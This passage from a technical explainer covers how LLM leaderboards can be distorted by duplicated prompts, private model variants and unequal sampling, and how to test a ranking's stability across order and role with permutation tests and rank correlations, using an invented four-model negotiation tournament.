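Copies of prompts can also affect ratings. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who keep improving their models to raise their Elo ratings. Improving the skill that appeared most often in the prompts raised ratings fastest, so successive models specialised in it at the expense of other skills. Adding prompts chosen for how well they separated the models made the specialisation stronger.

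Their alternative is an equilibrium rating, which treats the evaluation as a game. In the simplest version, two players each choose a model to send into a match, and may choose at random with whatever probabilities they like. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. The rating of a model *a* is the gain or loss from always choosing it while the opponent keeps to the equilibrium strategy:

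$$r(a)=u(a,\,x_{\text{opponent}})-u(x)$$

Here *u* is a player's expected result and *x* is the equilibrium. A model that belongs to the equilibrium has a rating of zero, and no model can have a positive rating.

In the example with A, B and C, each player chooses each model a third of the time. After someone adds the copy of C, C and its copy split C's third. A still meets B a third of the time and either C or its copy a third of the time, so its expected win rate stays at 50% and all the ratings stay at zero.

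The simple version has a serious weakness when there are no cycles. If one model beats every other, both players always choose it, and every other model's rating depends only on its results against that model. The ranking then has a fixed baseline again, and the ranking could change whenever a new model takes the lead.

Liu and colleagues avoid this with a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt and scores higher when the two models' answers differ clearly in quality. A second player, the "king", chooses a model and scores higher when its answer wins. The third, the "rebel", also chooses a model and tries to beat the king, but gets the worst possible score if both choose the same one. The rebel therefore has a reason to choose other models, even if one is the best overall. The published ratings are for the king's choices.

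A game may have several equilibria, and the ratings depend on which one the organiser uses. A common rule starts from strategies that spread the choices as evenly as possible, but adding copies of a model changes the split. With models A and B, each gets 50%, but with A and three copies of B, A gets only 25%. Liu and colleagues replace Shannon entropy, the usual measure of evenness, with one that treats similar choices as a single option. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related clone-invariant method that also rates a choice by the gain from switching to it.

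In the simulation, developers who aimed for high equilibrium ratings kept improving different skills. But if 80% of users ask for help with code, a ranking that treats those requests as redundant because it ignores how often a prompt appears will be a poor guide to what most users need. An average is more useful when the prompts are a fair sample of real use, and an equilibrium rating is more useful when anyone can add as many prompts or models as they like. Equilibrium ratings are also harder to interpret, because the difference between two of them doesn't give the chance that one model beats the other.

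### Private variants and unequal sampling

Model developers influence which models enter a public arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for letting large companies test several versions of a model privately and then publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each private rating has a 95% margin of error of ±10 Elo points, the highest of three ratings will exceed the true strength by about 4 points on average, the highest of ten by about 8, and the highest of 27 by about 10. All three errors are larger than the two-point gap at the top of Arena's table.

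LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for testing and that it published a score only for the version the developer released. If that score counts only votes cast after the developer chose the version, luck in the earlier votes doesn't inflate it, because the later votes don't depend on them. If the earlier votes count too, the inflation shrinks as new votes arrive. In both cases, private testing still has another advantage for developers, who can find out which version voters like best. That version may be better in general, or it may only suit people who vote in the arena.

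*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. It estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

Unequal sampling makes some ratings more precise than others. In the Chatbot Arena data that Daynauth and colleagues analysed, the model with the fewest results would have a margin of error five to six times as wide as that of the model with the most, if both faced similar opponents. Unequal sampling doesn't systematically raise or lower any model's rating if the results fit the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, frequent opponents have more influence on the ranking, much as copies do.

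Arena now reweights votes to correct for unequal sampling. Reweighting can limit the influence of frequent opponents, but it can't make a rating from a thousand votes as precise as one from thirty thousand. It also doesn't change how much each developer can learn from votes on its own models.

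## How to test a ranking against changes of order and role

A ranking can stay the same after a rerun, a bootstrap and a new set of opponents and still depend on which model plays the seller or speaks first. To test for this, an organiser has to vary order and role, then work out how much of the resulting change is due to chance.

1. Before any match, write down which conclusion has to survive (the winner, the top three or the whole order) and how much change would count against it.
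2. Have every pair of models play the same tasks in every order and role.
3. Rank the models separately in each condition, for example once as sellers and once as buyers.
4. Measure how much the rankings differ, both overall and at the places named in step 1.
5. Estimate how much they would differ if only chance varied.
6. Publish the scores for each condition, the models that change places and the number of comparisons that reverse.

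Step 1 matters because the same results can support one conclusion and undermine another. *PerfArena* (2026) ranks 13 models by how efficiently their code runs in seven programming languages. The full order for speed depends heavily on the language. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks second in C++ and tenth in Python. But no model significantly beats GPT-6 Astra in any language, so the results still support the claim that it is among the leaders.

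A threshold set in advance also stops the organiser from choosing afterwards what counts as good enough. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) required a median Kendall's tau of at least 0.8 between the rankings from five model judges and the ranking from human votes. The median was 0.667, so the hypothesis failed. Without the threshold, 0.667 could easily have been described as broad agreement.

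Using the same tasks throughout keeps differences between tasks from being mistaken for differences between roles. It also makes the test more sensitive when some tasks are harder for every model, as *evalci* (2026) points out for comparisons on exam questions.

### Four models that buy and sell

Suppose models A, B, C and D negotiate over 100 items. Each pair negotiates over every item twice, swapping roles the second time, and the seller wins if the price is above a fixed midpoint. That makes 1,200 negotiations. The organiser's main conclusion is which model comes first, and the secondary conclusions are the top two and the whole order.

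| Pair | First model wins both | Second model wins both | Seller wins both | Buyer wins both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 34 | 26 | 26 | 14 |
| A and C | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| A and D | 52 | 12 | 27 | 9 |
| B and C | 42 | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| B and D | 54 | 10 | 19 | 17 |
| C and D | 40 | 20 | 26 | 14 |

A beats B 60 times as the seller (34 + 26) and 48 times as the buyer (34 + 14). Each model's record is the sum of such figures.

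| Model | Wins as seller (of 300) | Wins as buyer (of 300) | All wins (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 209 | 159 | 368 |
| B | 188 | 172 | 360 |
| C | 155 | 121 | 276 |
| D | 114 | 82 | 196 |

A leads overall and among sellers, but B leads among buyers. A Bradley–Terry fit with separate strengths for selling and buying gives the same order for each role.

One of the six pairs of models changes places between the two rankings, so Kendall's tau is 0.67 and Spearman's rho is 0.8. Sellers won 55.5% of all negotiations, but an advantage that every model shares can't explain the change at the top. The organiser needs to know whether selling helps A more than it helps B.

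### Testing for slot effects that differ by model

The evidence comes from the 232 cases in which the winner changed when the models swapped roles. If the same model wins both times, it gains one win in each role, which is no evidence that either role suits it better.

Suppose the seller's advantage *g* is the same for all models, and one model leads the other in strength by *d*. With σ again turning log-odds into a probability,

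$$\frac{P(\text{seller wins both})}{P(\text{buyer wins both})}=\frac{\sigma(d+g)\,[1-\sigma(d-g)]}{[1-\sigma(d+g)]\,\sigma(d-g)}=e^{2g}$$

The strength difference cancels out, so if the advantage is shared, sellers should win the same proportion of reversed cases in every pair, apart from chance. This holds even if some items suit one model better than the other.

In the example, the seller won both times in 57 of 76 reversed cases (75%) when A faced C or D, but in only 40 of 76 (53%) when B faced the same two opponents. We can't tell from the negotiations between A and B which of them gains more from selling, because when the seller wins both times, each has one win as seller.

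A fuller test gives each model its own advantage, *h*, and replaces 2*g* with *h*ᵢ + *h*ⱼ. The best-fitting values are about 0.8 for A, −0.2 for B and 0.3 for C and D. If A negotiated with a copy of itself, the seller would win about 69% of the time, compared with 45% for two copies of B. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the two versions fit, gives a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that if all four models shared one advantage, chance would produce an improvement in fit at least this large about 4% of the time.

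A non-significant result would not have proved that the advantage is the same for every model. Butler and Whelan warn that a single order effect may fit only because there are too few results to reveal separate effects. A significant result may also have a simpler cause than a quirk of one model. Slot effects can vary with strength, which *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* allows for. But if stronger models gained more from selling, A and B should gain about equally, since their overall results are close.

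### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test shows how much the rankings would differ by chance. If selling helped every model equally, it would not matter which models were in the cases where the seller won both times.

1. Measure how far A's lead over B moves between roles. A is 21 wins ahead among sellers and 13 behind among buyers, so its lead moves by 34 wins.
2. Collect the 232 reversed cases. The seller won both times in 149 and the buyer in 83.
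3. Shuffle the labels "seller won both" and "buyer won both" among these cases, keeping their totals the same.
4. Recount the wins in each role, rank the models again and record how far A's lead moves.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a total of 9,999 times.

The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that move the lead by at least 34}}{9{,}999+1}$$

*UtilityBench* (2026) uses this formula for a different shuffle test. The 1s added in the formula count the real result as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can't be zero.

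Shuffling changes the role in which a model won but not its total number of wins, so A and B remain the top two. The movement averages zero over many shuffles, with a standard deviation of about 12 wins. A movement of 34 or more in either direction happens about once in 200 shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.005. This p-value is lower than the 0.04 from the earlier test because the comparison is between the two leading models only, rather than for any difference among all four.

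The same idea works with more than two conditions. *PerfArena* shuffles the language labels within each programming problem, refits the rankings and repeats this 1,000 times. With a median of 661 comparisons per pair of models, speed rankings for pairs of languages had an average tau of 0.50, compared with 0.72 after shuffling, so language changed the order more than chance would. On a second set of only ten problems, with about 51 comparisons per pair of models, tau was 0.55, compared with 0.54 after shuffling. The taus before shuffling are similar in the two sets, but only the first is below its shuffled value. The smaller set could still have hidden a language effect as large as the one in the larger set.

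A test that shuffles model labels should shuffle related tasks together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software environments, groups its tasks into 14 families that share features. To compare two models, it either swaps or keeps their labels across each whole family, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 arrangements. With five families there would be 32 arrangements, and a two-sided p-value could not fall below about 6%, however large the difference between the models.

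If the organiser can't run the same tasks in every condition, repeat runs are another way to measure how much the ranking varies by chance. *BenchBrowser* (2026) offers a less demanding substitute, which is to draw two random samples of equal size from the same condition and compare their rankings.

### The verdict on the example

A's first place is not stable across roles, because A is not first among buyers and its lead over B changes between the roles by more than chance would explain. B leads A by 13 wins among buyers, but the 95% margin of error is about 23 wins, so this doesn't prove that B is the better buyer. A's overall lead of eight wins out of 600 is also well within chance, and different role weights could reverse it.

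A and B remain the top two in both roles. Each finishes at least 33 wins ahead of C, and C finishes about 40 ahead of D. The full ranking changes only because A and B swap places. A fair report would list A and B as joint leaders. It would also include A's larger gain from selling and the 39% of item-by-item comparisons that changed winners when the models exchanged roles.

Publishing the scores for each condition lets readers check a reported change in ranking. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, ranked six models by the coherence of their customer-support dialogues in several languages. They report a tau of −0.06 between the Estonian and Hungarian rankings, which would mean that the orders are unrelated. But their published average scores put the models in nearly the same order in both languages, with only one pair reversed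 and one tied, which gives a tau of about 0.8.

### LivingArena's two controls

*LivingArena*, in which models question one another, tested its ranking of ten models against two rule changes. Models normally choose the subjects of their questions, so a model might rank well by asking mostly about its best subject. The first control therefore ran six complete tournaments, each restricted to one subject, and weighted them equally. The second control reduced the strategic guidance given to questioners by removing the running score, the language about attacking weaknesses and the demand for ever harder questions, but it kept the match history and the scoring rule.

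Spearman's rho between the usual ranking and the new one was 0.976 for equal subjects and 0.964 for reduced guidance. In the published rankings, four models moved by one place each with equal subjects, so the squared shifts add up to 4. With reduced guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to eighth, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rose one place, so the squared shifts add up to 6.

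$$\rho_{\text{subjects}}=1-\frac{6\times 4}{10\,(10^2-1)}=0.976,\qquad \rho_{\text{guidance}}=1-\frac{6\times 6}{10\,(10^2-1)}=0.964$$

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the first two places in both controls, and the same five models filled the top five. The results therefore support conclusions about the winner and the top five, but not about the whole order, which changed.

It is harder to tell whether the two-place fall was more than chance, because *LivingArena* reports no repeat runs of each condition. The closest it has to a repeated run is its main tournament and the later run that served as the comparison for reduced guidance. Their rankings differ only by a swap of ninth and tenth place (rho = 0.988). They were not exact repeats, though, since the judges rejected about 16% of questions in the main tournament and 24% in the later run.

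Claude Opus 4.6's fall from 83 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 13 behind, a change of 96 points, could be luck. *LivingArena* uses sequential Elo with *K* = 32, and by the 13√*K* rule the gap between two such ratings has a typical error of about 74 points. The change in that gap between two separate runs then has a typical error of about 104 points.

Equal weighting also hides large differences between subjects. In the tournament on the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.2 came first, although it ranks ninth in the combined result, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last, although it ranks fifth. The rank correlation (rho) between that subject's ranking and the combined ranking is 0.26. Most of the disagreement is probably noise, because questioners exposed a failure in only about 13 of the 900 rounds (1.4%).

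Neither control varied the instructions to the answerers or the judges, so the ranking might depend on those instructions, such as the one telling answerers to sound confident. *LivingArena* also did not reword its questions to see whether the answers changed. Its controls show that the ranking holds up fairly well when a whole tournament runs under slightly different rules, but they do not show that results on individual questions would hold up.

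### What a high rank correlation can hide

The correlation of 0.964 would have been the same if the leader had fallen to third and the next two models had each moved up one place. Spearman's formula gives every place the same importance, but most readers care far more about first place than eighth. In a ranking of 20 models, swapping the top two leaves rho above 0.998.

Adding clearly weaker models raises the correlation further. If the invented tournament had six more models, all well below D and in the same order in both roles, rho would rise from 0.8 to 0.99 and tau from 0.67 to 0.96, even though A and B would still change places.

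Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found this pattern among 75 search systems. Rankings based on a language model's judgements and on human judgements had a tau of 0.89 across all the systems, but only 0.51 among the top 20. The system that ranked first under the model's judgements ranked fifth under the human ones. Some drop was inevitable, because closely matched systems are harder to rank and people had judged the results of only 27 searches. Even so, the overall tau was a poor guide to whether the two methods agreed on the top systems.

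*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes that tau is easier to interpret when converted to (1 − τ)/2, the share of model pairs that change order. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the rankings from two model judges had a tau of 0.64, so the judges disagreed about the order of roughly 8 of 45 pairs. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the leaderboard.

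The share of individual verdicts that reverse can't replace tau. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that agreed with people on exactly the same share of verdicts, but their rankings matched the human ranking to different degrees, depending on whether their errors fell on closely matched models or on models far apart in strength.

An organiser can also overstate the change. Ten models form 45 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level will produce about two false alarms even if order and role have no effect. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, finds that results from several models support claims about which is better only after the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons and matches results question by question.

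Treating related results as independent also causes false alarms. Two negotiations over the same item count as one comparison, as do two verdicts on the same pair of answers, so the invented tournament has 600 comparisons, not 1,200. *PerfArena* found significant speed differences in 53 of 78 pairs of models when it resampled each combination of problem and language separately, but in only 42 when it resampled whole problems, keeping all the languages together.

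### How many matches are enough?

For closely matched models, a rough calculation is enough to plan a test. Let *F* again be the difference between a model's win rates in the first and second slot. Over *m* matches, the first slot's win rate exceeds 50% by *F*/2 on average and has a standard error of 0.5/√*m*. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

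$$\frac F2=2.8\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt m}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad m\approx\frac{8}{F^2}$$

Detecting that two models have different slot effects takes about four times as many matches, because it requires comparing two estimated effects, each based on half of the matches.

| Size of the effect | Matches to detect a shared slot effect | Matches to detect a difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
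| 20 percentage points | 200 | 800 |
| 10 points | 800 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 78,400 |

The last column counts only the two models' matches against other opponents. Playing the same tasks in both slots reduces all these numbers. If the winner changes on a share *r* of the tasks, the organiser needs only about 2*r* times the number of matches in the table, or 40% of that number when *r* is 20%.

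In the invented tournament, A and B played 800 matches against C and D, and the winner changed in 38% of those cases. That many matches were enough to detect a difference of about 17 percentage points, almost exactly the difference observed. With half as many, the organiser would probably have missed it and might have concluded that the ranking didn't depend on role.

Testing the whole order takes the most data, because at least one pair of neighbouring models is usually very close. *STRABLE* (2026) shows that the disagreement between two independent benchmarks eventually shrinks exponentially as both grow, but at a rate set by the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. In MathDuels, where each model wrote 30 problems, Xu and colleagues found that sampling error alone left models with an average range of five possible places out of 19. A change of role would have to move a model in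 the middle of the ranking further than that to be distinguishable from chance.

Even large tournaments can be too small for some of these tests. Eight chess models that play 100 games per pair produce 2,800 games. Ignoring draws, that is enough to detect an average difference in win rate of about five percentage points between White and Black. But any two of those models together play only 1,200 games against the other six, so the test can reliably detect a difference in how much the two gain from White only if it is at least about 16 percentage points.
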